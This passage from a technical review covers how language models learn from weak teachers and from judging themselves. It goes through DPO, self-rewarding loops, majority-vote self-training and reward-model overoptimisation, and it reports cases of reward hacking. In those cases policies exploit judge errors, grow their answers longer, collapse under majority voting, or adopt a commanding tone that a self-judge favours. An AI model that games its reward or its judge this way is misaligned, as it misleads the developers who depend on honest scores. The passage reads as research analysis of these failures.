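(better teacher's direction) − (worse teacher's direction),

where both directions have length 1. The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so this difference always points partly towards it, however bad both teachers are. It also contains their errors, which can do harm. The student improves at first if

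(c₁ − c₂)(1 − c₀²) > c₀ · m.

Here c₁, c₂ and c₀ are the cosines of the angles between the correct direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, respectively. The number m measures how closely the errors in the difference align with the student's errors.

In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular, so m is usually close to zero. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. The theorem also requires small training steps and a suitable stopping point.

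The guaranteed gain can be very small. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. It returns to 80% once the student has moved about twice as far, and further training lowers it towards 57%, which is worse than either teacher. As with the bold headings, moving in this direction helps at first but does harm if taken too far.

Teachers that make similar mistakes are more useful, because subtracting one teacher from the other cancels the errors they share. In the extreme case where both teachers err in the same direction, their difference is a classifier with 85% accuracy, better than the student or either teacher. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family.

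### What else differs between two models

Two models differ in more than quality. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer, with probabilities p₊(y | x), and another writes every rejected answer, with probabilities p₋(y | x). The best possible way to guess which of two answers is the chosen one is then a Bradley-Terry model with the score log(p₊ / p₋). Putting that score into the formula for the optimum gives the policy that DPO approaches with unlimited data:

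q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]^(1/β).

Training therefore favours anything the first model writes more often than the second, whether or not it is better. If the first model is twice as likely as the second to write an answer, then at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies that answer's probability by about 1,000 relative to an answer both models write equally often. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

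*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how accurately such features predict the label. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, guessing from bullet points alone identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't change this.

Their experiments contradict the claim that answer pairs from small models are as good as judged ones. They compared data from single pairs of models with an existing dataset in which a language model had ranked many models' answers to the same prompts. The judged data improved all six policies they tested. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made half of the policies worse, and the others either stayed about where they started or ended well behind the same policies trained on judged data. Replacing Qwen3-4B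 with a 32-billion-parameter model, or using other model families, didn't close the gap. For OLMo2-1B, the model the dataset was designed for, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the single pairs lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points.

The shortcuts were easy to find. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, while in the judged data the chosen answer was longer in 55%. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated one model pair's chosen answers from its rejected ones. Drawing answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, helped three of the four policies in that test, but results stayed well below those with judged data.

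Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences directly, so they have only indirect evidence that these differences caused the poor results. They also didn't repeat the combination of policy and answers that had matched Tülu 3. Together, the two studies suggest that a single pair of models can work but is not a dependable replacement for a judge.

At least one later family of open models has adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think with DPO on preference pairs whose two responses came from models of clearly different ability. It reports that this improved results across a wide range of benchmarks, whereas training the fine-tuned model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that these pairs and judged pairs complement each other, and that neither is strictly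 better.

### Transferring a weak teacher's change

The ratio p₊ / p₋ can also come from a single weak model, where p₊ describes the model after training and p₋ describes it before. The student then learns what training changed in the teacher, without having to copy the teacher's overall ability.

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version so that the change in its log-probability for each answer, multiplied by γ, would match the change in the small model's. When γ is below 1, the large model is trained toward a bigger change than the small one underwent.

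On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, DPO raised the small model's win rate only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Training the large model on the small model's change raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training it directly with DPO on the same data left it at 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues can't explain why the gain was larger in the large model. A small γ could account for some of the difference. In a dialogue experiment they used 0.1, which makes the target ten times the weak model's change in log-probability.

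In this case the small teacher passed on GPT-4's preferences, which it had learned from UltraFeedback. The benchmark's scores also came from a language model, and the large model's accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the ratio as a reward on answers the student writes itself. Each token scores well if training made the teacher more likely to write it, and the usual drift penalty applies.

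Suppose training raised the teacher's probability for some next word from 10% to 20%, and the student already gives that word 40%. Imitating the trained teacher would lower the student's probability to 20%, while applying the teacher's change with a penalty weight of 1 would raise it to 60%.

The main teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Training it on-policy to imitate the final teacher lowered its score to about 50%, while transferring the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher raised it to 63.1%. The same method raised another student from 72.5% to 77.6%.

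*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) also confirms that plain imitation of a weaker teacher can make a student worse. A stronger student fell towards its teacher's level even though it trained only on the beginnings of its own answers. Training on correct data as well can counteract this. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that a small, briefly trained teacher improved a larger model's accuracy by 1.3% in pretraining, provided that the ordinary training text was given enough weight alongside the teacher's predictions.

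Feng and colleagues trained a student that surpassed its teacher, using no answer checker on the student. But the teacher had trained against one, so information about correct answers reached the student through the teacher. The practical benefit is that the transfer takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. In their comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours on the small model and 320 hours on the large one, while the transfer took about four hours on a quarter as many processors.

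The reward is also an imperfect guide, because with some settings the student earned a higher reward but solved fewer problems. Feng and colleagues attribute this to text to which the teacher assigns low probability both before and after training, where the ratio can be large without meaning much. Training on longer answers seemed to make the problem worse. After 40 steps, a student trained on the first 2,000 tokens of its answers averaged 48.8% on the AIME problems, and one trained on the first 6,000 averaged 45.6%. The researchers compared these settings on the same competitions they used for their main results, which may make those results look somewhat better than they are.

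### How bad can the teacher be?

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) trained a copy of the student so aggressively on a fixed set of answers that its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 68.5% to 36.4%. They then used this damaged model as the teacher, rewarding the student with the log-ratio between it and an earlier stage of its training. The student improved from 68.5% to 71.1%, nearly twice the teacher's score.

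The choice of comparison was essential, since the ratio between the damaged model and the original student brought no improvement. The teacher's poor final performance shows that a teacher's ability needn't limit what a student can learn from its changes. But this teacher had trained on whether each answer was correct, so it wasn't working from its own judgment of quality.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, came closer to removing the checker. For each possible next token, they took the difference between two weak models' raw scores, added it to the score from the student's starting model, and trained the student to match the result. One version used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as released, with no answer key. Those two models averaged 14.9% and 1.7% on four mathematics benchmarks. Training with their difference raised the 8-billion-parameter student's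 average from 17.0% to 23.0% on the same benchmarks, and from 57.6% to 58.8% on three programming benchmarks.

Pairing Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning worked much better, raising the same student to 51.8% in mathematics. The trained teacher scored 48.8%, and a student that only imitated that teacher scored 46.5%. This teacher's training had also relied on an answer checker. A third version needed reference solutions because it gave a small model correct and wrong hints.

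Much of the improvement probably came from ability the student already had. Yu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning turned off, and Qwen3-4B solved 21.6% of the AIME 2024 problems that way. The Qwen3-4B that Feng and colleagues started from solved 72.5%. An 8-billion-parameter student that starts at 26.1% could therefore improve a lot without learning any new mathematics.

### Adding an answer checker for the student

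Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, kept a checker in the student's training and gave the teacher a smaller role. At each token, the checker's reward determines how the student's probabilities should change. The method amplifies, by up to 50%, the part of that change that lies along the teacher's own change. It does so even when the reward pushes the student away from what the teacher learned.

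The teacher therefore can't teach anything by itself. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, there is no change to enlarge. In one experiment, a small student rarely wrote valid answers, and its accuracy stayed below 20%, compared with 40.5% for plain imitation of a larger teacher.

The study also ran the other methods on the same tasks, which makes it possible to separate the teacher's contribution from the checker's. The table shows averages for competition mathematics, logic puzzles and text-manipulation puzzles. The teacher scored 44.0 and the student started at 13.2. The student's results are averages over five points during training, so they also reflect how quickly it learned.

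| What guided the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher's final policy | 45.7 |
| Teacher's change, as used by Feng and colleagues | 37.8 |
| Teacher's change, as used by Yu and colleagues | 49.2 |
| Answer checker alone (GRPO) | 45.4 |
| Answer checker, with the teacher's change enlarging its effect | 60.8 |

The checker alone brought the student slightly above the teacher, so the 60.8 is not evidence that a student can surpass its teacher on the teacher's signal. The teacher added the 15.4 points between the last two rows. With the teacher's change alone, one method scored above the teacher and the other scored below it. Park and colleagues ran both methods with the settings from the original papers, and tuning those settings for these tasks might have improved the results.

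Even with a correct checker, a student guided by how its teacher changed during training can learn something unwanted. On a puzzle about a coloured cube, the teacher's answers became much shorter early in its training. A student guided by the teacher's full change also learned to write shorter answers, and its accuracy levelled off at 52.5%, below that of a student trained with the checker alone. A student guided only by the teacher's change from step 30 onward, after most of the shortening had happened, reached 89.5%.

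## Models that judge themselves

When a model grades its own answers, the policy and the judge start out equally good at writing. Exceeding the judge as a writer means writing better answers than the same model wrote before training. This is the hardest kind of progress to explain, because nobody outside the model tells it which answers are better.

The generation-verification gap is part of the explanation, but it is limited and can shrink during training. The judge may also improve or worsen as the policy changes.

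### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known version comes from Yuan and colleagues, who worked with Llama 2 70B in early 2024. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which they kept only if the grades agreed with people's rankings. Each round of self-judged training then ran as follows:

1. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
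3. The same model graded every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair, unless they tied.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the updated model did both jobs in the next round.

The paper counts the fine-tuned model as iteration 1, so its three iterations include only two rounds of self-judged training.

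| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but another language model judged the answers, and they more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They too preferred the later iterations to the baseline, by growing margins. Accuracy fell slightly on the two tests with answer keys. The training prompts had little to do with those tests, so the model may have lost some skills that the training didn't exercise.

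Yuan and colleagues found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, even when GPT-4 judged the responses. They concluded that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

The loop relied partly on outside judgment. The researchers used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints during training and decide when to stop. People's rankings also accounted for most of the judge's improvement. Fine-tuning on the grading examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two self-judged rounds together added three percentage points.

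A simpler design keeps the judge fixed. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used human preference data to train Llama 2 7B both to answer requests and to pick the better of two answers. They then made two copies, froze one as the judge and trained the other on its choices. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The judge's own answers won 20.3% of the comparisons and the trained policy's won 44.9%, so by GPT-4's verdicts the policy clearly wrote better answers than its judge.

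The judge in this experiment agreed with people on only 67.8% of held-out pairs. Even so, training on its choices between new answers worked better than running DPO directly on the human preferences, which gave a win rate of 35.1%. The information about what people like still came from people, and the judge applied it to answers that nobody had ranked.

### Training the judge as well

If a model gets better at writing answers but not at judging them, it will eventually be unable to tell which of its answers are better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by having the model also judge its own judgments.

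The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. The researchers built preference pairs from the answers as before, except that they chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers and rejected the longest of the low-scoring ones, to keep answers from getting longer. For each prompt, they also took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its written judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The best and worst judgments according to these comparisons became a preference pair for training the judge.

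The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for answer length. In both versions, the starting model had a win rate of 25.5% after fine-tuning on examples of grading.

| Round | Trains only the writing | Also trains the judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Without judge training, the gains almost stopped after the third round. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the same model's score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the fourth round, a drop within the margin of error. With judge training, scores kept rising on both benchmarks.

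It is less clear whether better judging caused the difference. After four rounds, the researchers had each model pick its best and worst answers from a set and compared its choices with GPT-4's. The model with judge training agreed 64.5% of the time, and the model without it 64.4%. The model with judge training had a larger lead on pairs that GPT-4 had selected, 57.4% to 53.0%, but there were only 170 of these pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell back.

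The model also quickly got worse at judging judgments. When two judgments of the same answer gave different scores, the untrained model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time, so its choices were almost useless for telling which judgment was more accurate. The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, leaving little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Between judgments with equal scores, the model increasingly preferred whichever came first. The researchers stopped training the judging after the first two rounds and trained only the writing in the last two.

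Adding another level of judging therefore moves the need for an accurate judge up to that level, where nobody checks the judgments.

### Why the gains fade

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found the same slowdown with a different kind of self-judgment. They took models already trained with DPO and scored each answer by how much the last round of training had raised its log-probability. They subtracted a penalty for length and mixed some of the original preference data back in.

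This method raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 18.2% to 25.1% after one round and 27.6% after two. The win rate of a smaller model, Zephyr, rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%. When the researchers instead prompted Zephyr to grade its own answers, its win rate rose to 15.4% and then fell to 14.1%. They also report no continuous improvement beyond three rounds with their own method.

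The formula for the optimum suggests why. Suppose the judge's scores stay the same, every round reaches the optimum, and each new round penalises drift only from the latest policy. The first round multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), and the second round multiplies it by the same factor again. After k rounds, the result is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β),

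which is what a single round would have produced with the penalty weight β/k. More rounds with an unchanged judge are only a stronger dose of the same optimisation.

For the made-up prompt above, where the judge scored a worthless answer highest, a second round at β = 0.1 would undo more than half of the first round's improvement, and five rounds would reduce average quality almost to zero.

In the ideal case, the scores Chen and colleagues used have exactly this effect, because the change in log-probability over one round ranks answers in the same order as that round's scores. Their length penalty and the old data they mixed in change the direction a little, and real training stops well short of the optimum.

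A judge that changes between rounds can in principle avoid this pattern. But nothing in the argument makes the third round special, and the evidence for stopping there is limited to a few models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly scored by other language models. The number of useful rounds should depend on the size of each step, the supply of new prompts and the judge's errors.

### The sharpening account

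*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats self-improvement as a matter of computation. On this view, the model already contains information that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out, so self-training can improve the model without contradicting the basic fact of information theory that processing data can't add information about the world to it.

Suppose a model begins an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 6%. After "B" there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "A" and misses the most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Huang and colleagues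 prove that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known for it.

They call training *sharpening* when it moves probability towards the answers in which the model is most confident. In their main analysis, an answer's score is simply its log-probability under the starting policy. With that score, the formula for the optimum becomes

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

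Suppose a model gives three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. With β = 0.1, the most likely answer rises to 99.6%. The model is then nearly perfect on this prompt if that answer is right, but if the 30% answer is right, the model has almost stopped giving the correct answer.

Suppose all prompts look like this, and the right answer is always either the favourite or the runner-up. If the favourite is right on 60% of prompts, accuracy starts at 42% and approaches 60% as β falls. If the favourite is right on 30%, accuracy falls from 36% towards 30%. As long as learning on one prompt doesn't affect another, sharpening can't make a model right on more prompts than the number where its favourite answer was right at the start.

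The experiments suggest that the answers a model is more confident in are often more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the one with the highest probability. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely word at each step. On competition mathematics, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on their selected answers kept much of the accuracy gain without the repeated sampling.

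Fine-tuning on selected answers works only if the highest-scoring answer appears among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that its worst-case performance is close to the best possible when the starting policy gives that answer enough probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can partly avoid this requirement, but neither method changes which answer scores highest.

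This analysis does not fully cover models that are prompted to judge their own answers, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. Such a model can give a high grade to an answer it would rarely write, and it may use knowledge in grading that it doesn't use in writing. But its grades must still track quality on the answers that the policy currently writes.

### A guarantee of consistency

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, extends the analysis from one round to many. Its central quantity is the policy condition number κ, the average over prompts of

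1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer).

If the favourite answer always has a probability of 50%, κ is 2, and if it always has a probability of 1%, κ is 100. Long answers can make κ very large, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token. If a favourite answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, so κ is about 38,000.

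The paper's first theorem describes what a single round can't do. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For any self-rewarding algorithm that trains on n samples, there is some hard case in which the share of failures is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ · log M / n),

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number and M is the number of models that training could choose between. Four times as many samples halve this bound. If κ₀ is about as large as n, the bound doesn't become small at all, so a model with no clear favourites can't reliably become confident in a single round.

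Repeated rounds remove the problem. The paper proves that the influence of the starting condition number shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, leaving an error that falls in proportion to 1/√n. For example, if two answers start at 52% and 48%, β = 1, and each round uses the latest log-probabilities as scores, then every round squares the odds between them. The favourite has 93% after five rounds and more than 99% after six.

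The paper's title overstates this result. The score in the theorem is the model's own log-probability, and the "optimal" response in its definition of failure is the one with the highest probability under the model. The theorem doesn't refer to correct answers or to what people prefer. If the 52% answer is wrong, the theorem describes how the model's probability concentrates on it anyway.

So the paper proves that a model's answers will come to match its own preferences. Guaranteeing true quality would require assuming that the model's favourite answers are good, which is most of what a developer wants to know. The theorem also assumes that the favourite keeps a minimum probability and a minimum lead over its closest rival throughout training. Its score differs from the grades in Yuan and colleagues' loop, which people's rankings had helped to shape, so the theorem doesn't directly explain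 their results.

### Majority votes as labels

A popular way to turn self-agreement into a reward is majority voting. The model answers a mathematics problem many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every solution that reached this answer receives a reward. Zuo and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning and reported that a model trained this way can become more accurate than its own initial majority vote.

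That result goes beyond what sharpening on separate problems allows. If training on one problem did not affect answers to the others, it could at best make the model always give its initial majority answer, and accuracy could not exceed that of the initial vote. To exceed it, the model must learn something on one problem that changes its answers to another, so that later votes can be right where earlier ones were wrong.

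Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, had already trained models on majority-vote labels with several rounds of DPO. The first round used GPT-4o's answers as labels, and later rounds used the majority vote among the model's own answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, each round of voting used new problems. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark, scored against an answer key, rose from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8%. These gains are small, but they continued through all five rounds.

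A second model, Mathstral 7B, voted on the same problems in every round. Its score rose from 66.7% to 68.6% in two rounds and then slipped to 68.2%. That drop alone could be chance, but in programming the researchers could see that the labels themselves stopped improving. The models wrote programs, ran them on made-up inputs and took the most common output as the expected one. After the initial training, 62.7% of these tests were right. This rose to 66.8% after another round and stayed there. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model runs out of things to learn from a fixed set of problems.

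Despite errors in the home-made tests, a model trained with them solved 17.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 16.9% for one trained with the human-written tests. This was probably because there were more of them, about ten per problem compared with five human-written ones. When the researchers cut the home-made tests to five per problem, the share of problems solved fell to 14.8%.

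Longer reinforcement learning has worked less well. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared majority voting with other rewards that come from the model itself, such as a reward for low uncertainty about the next word. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method. The choice of starting model affected when accuracy fell more than the training settings did, and models whose confidence matched their correctness went longer before declining. The reward can keep rising as accuracy falls, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with its own majority vote.

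However, He and colleagues also found that training on a small set of up to 128 problems didn't lead to collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Training on a small set could improve reasoning even when every initial majority vote was wrong, so a wrong label can evidently still reinforce a useful way of working.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

Sharpening alone can't explain why more training data makes matters worse, because it treats each problem separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share.

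In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The model answers "yes" with probability p and takes a vote among three attempts. The average push towards "yes" is then

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when "yes" is ahead and negative when "no" is ahead, so each problem drifts towards whichever answer is already ahead. Ding then adds one parameter that affects all problems, such as a general tendency to say "yes".

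Suppose half the problems start at p = 0.6 and half at p = 0.4. Their pushes on the shared parameter are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. Now suppose chance raises every p by 0.02. The pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039, so the shared parameter moves further towards "yes", which increases the imbalance again. This continues as long as most problems have p between 0.21 and 0.79. Once most are outside that range, a small shift common to all the problems dies away.

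Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Parameters that matter to only one problem receive a smaller share of the training as the number of problems grows, so individual preferences take longer to settle. The shared parameter collects pushes from all the problems and doesn't slow down. Ding estimates that collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds about

log(1/δ) / (λ² · log(0.096/F)),

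where λ is the strength of the shared effect, δ is the size of the initial chance nudge, and F is the starting push on a problem that leans towards "yes". With invented values of λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 660 problems if favourite answers start at 60%, and about 3,400 if they start at 70%. Doubling λ divides either limit by four.

Simulations of the model matched these predictions, including the sharp threshold. Ding then trained a small transformer on its own votes. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, the theory predicted collapse poorly there. Estimates from the untrained network ranked runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

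The theory may also help explain why Jiao and colleagues saw steady gains with a very large pool of problems. Their models had already trained on GPT-4o's solutions and assigned fairly high probability to many answers, which protects against collapse in Ding's model. DPO also limited how far each round could move the policy. Nobody has tested whether these differences explain the steady gains.

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping its answers varied across problems. In the small transformer, this stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still fell.

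### Self-judges and stronger judges

The most direct test of a self-judge is to replace it with a better one and keep everything else the same. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They used only problems the model had solved in all eight attempts, so every solution was correct and the judge had to rank them by other qualities, such as clarity. They tested whether training on the better solutions would help the model with problems it couldn't yet solve reliably.

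The researchers trained on the rankings with DPO and, separately, with a ranking loss that includes no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 67.8%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own comparisons | 69.3% | 55.4% |
| The model's certainty about each word | 71.2% | 70.5% |
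| Qwen3-30B's comparisons | 75.5% | 70.3% |

DPO gained 7.7 points with the stronger judge and 1.5 with the self-judge. Under the ranking loss, the model's own comparisons hurt performance more than random ones did. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the stronger judge's, so it tended slightly to rank the worse solution higher, by the stronger judge's ranking. Rankings by certainty had a correlation of 0.56 with the stronger judge's.

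The advantage of a stronger judge nearly disappeared on long sums. The researchers trained on easy sums and tested on harder ones, where the untrained model was right 10.6% of the time. With the ranking loss, the self-judge raised this to 18.8%, the stronger judge to 19.7% and the model's own certainty to 22.4%. This fits the sharpening account, since in simple arithmetic the solutions the model is surest of may also use the most dependable method. Different kinds of self-judging should also be considered separately, because the same small model's word probabilities contained useful information while its stated opinions were misleading.

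These results come from one very small model, and larger models generally judge their own answers better. But even a competent self-judge may reward something other than the goal of the training.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and compared every pair in both orders. If the order changed its preference, the pair counted as a tie. The judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed at every training step.

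Before training, the judge appeared sound. When it gave the same verdict on a pair of human-written arguments in both orders, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time. After training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the policy's decision in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. People often take this kind of consistency as a sign of good moral reasoning.

The model became more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. Given personal conflicts told from either person's point of view, it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). By its own scoring, it accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, and scoring by a larger model showed a change in the same direction. Its accuracy on a test of identifying a fable's moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

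The policy had mainly learned a more commanding tone, which the judge's preferences rewarded. Its arguments used "must" and "should" much more and explained their reasons with "because" less. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't train a policy against a separate, fixed judge, so their results can't show whether the harm came from self-judging or from rewarding persuasive arguments in general. They also ran each version of the training only once, although the same split between consistency and judgment appeared in all three versions.

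### Judges that learn from checkable tasks

A judge gains no outside information by training on its own opinions, but it can keep learning from tasks whose answers a program can check. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a large open model, describes how the model judges its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot also trains the model's judging on new answers to problems with checkable results, so that the judge keeps up with the policy.

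When a model judges itself, the judge can change during training, so the limits on fixed judges no longer apply in the same form. Results from a checker that marks answers right or wrong may distinguish between possibilities that look identical to a fixed judge. But a checker works only on problems whose answers can be verified, such as those in mathematics and programming. For a poem or a piece of advice, the method depends on whether better judgment in those fields carries over.

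Evidence is mixed on whether improving a model in one role also improves it in another. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training the model only to write better answers also made its judgments agree slightly more with human rankings. In the moral-argument study, the policy became more consistent in its own decisions but less consistent as a judge, and the share of pairs on which its preference depended on the order of the two items rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. Neither experiment trained the judge on checkable tasks, so they show only that a model can improve in one role without improving in the other.

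Simpler methods can also bring in outside information. Chen and colleagues replaced half of each round's self-labelled pairs with pairs from the original preference data. Over two rounds, this mix worked better than using only original or only self-labelled pairs, although after the first round it was only 0.15 points ahead of self-labelled pairs alone.

He and colleagues tested a more demanding alternative, in which the reward comes from checking answers to problems that are easier to verify than to solve. Accuracy kept improving, whereas they had seen it rise and then fall when rewards were based on the model's confidence. They call this evidence preliminary.

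## Gains that exist only in a judge's eyes

Many of the experiments on self-judging and on learning from weak answers used another language model to score the policy. That score is good evidence of true quality only if the scoring model doesn't share the errors that the policy learned to exploit. Researchers can test for shared errors by training a policy against one judge and scoring it with another.

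### A reward model standing in for people

The best-known version of this test comes from OpenAI. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout a training run, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This gold-standard judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. In this experiment the gold score is the truth by definition, so if it falls while a smaller model's score rises, the smaller model's errors must be the cause.

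The researchers used both reinforcement learning, mostly without a drift penalty, and best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's score to zero. The gold scores then fit these formulas:

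- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α measures the early benefit of optimisation, and β measures the damage from overdoing it. Each method has its own values for both. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would lower the gold score to about 0.66, although the small judge would rate that answer higher than the best of 150.

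Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data led to higher gold scores, but judges of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't exploit the judge's errors noticeably sooner. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

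If the small judges' errors and the answers' quality had been independent and normally distributed, more optimisation would have kept raising the gold score, as in the light-tailed case described earlier. But the gold score fell, so the errors must have had a different distribution or depended on features of the answers, as in the earlier example where the worst answer had the highest score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. The pattern is therefore not limited to one algorithm. But the gold-standard judge in these experiments was also a model with errors, and the curves can't show what happens when a policy exploits those errors too.

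### A policy that fooled the gold standard

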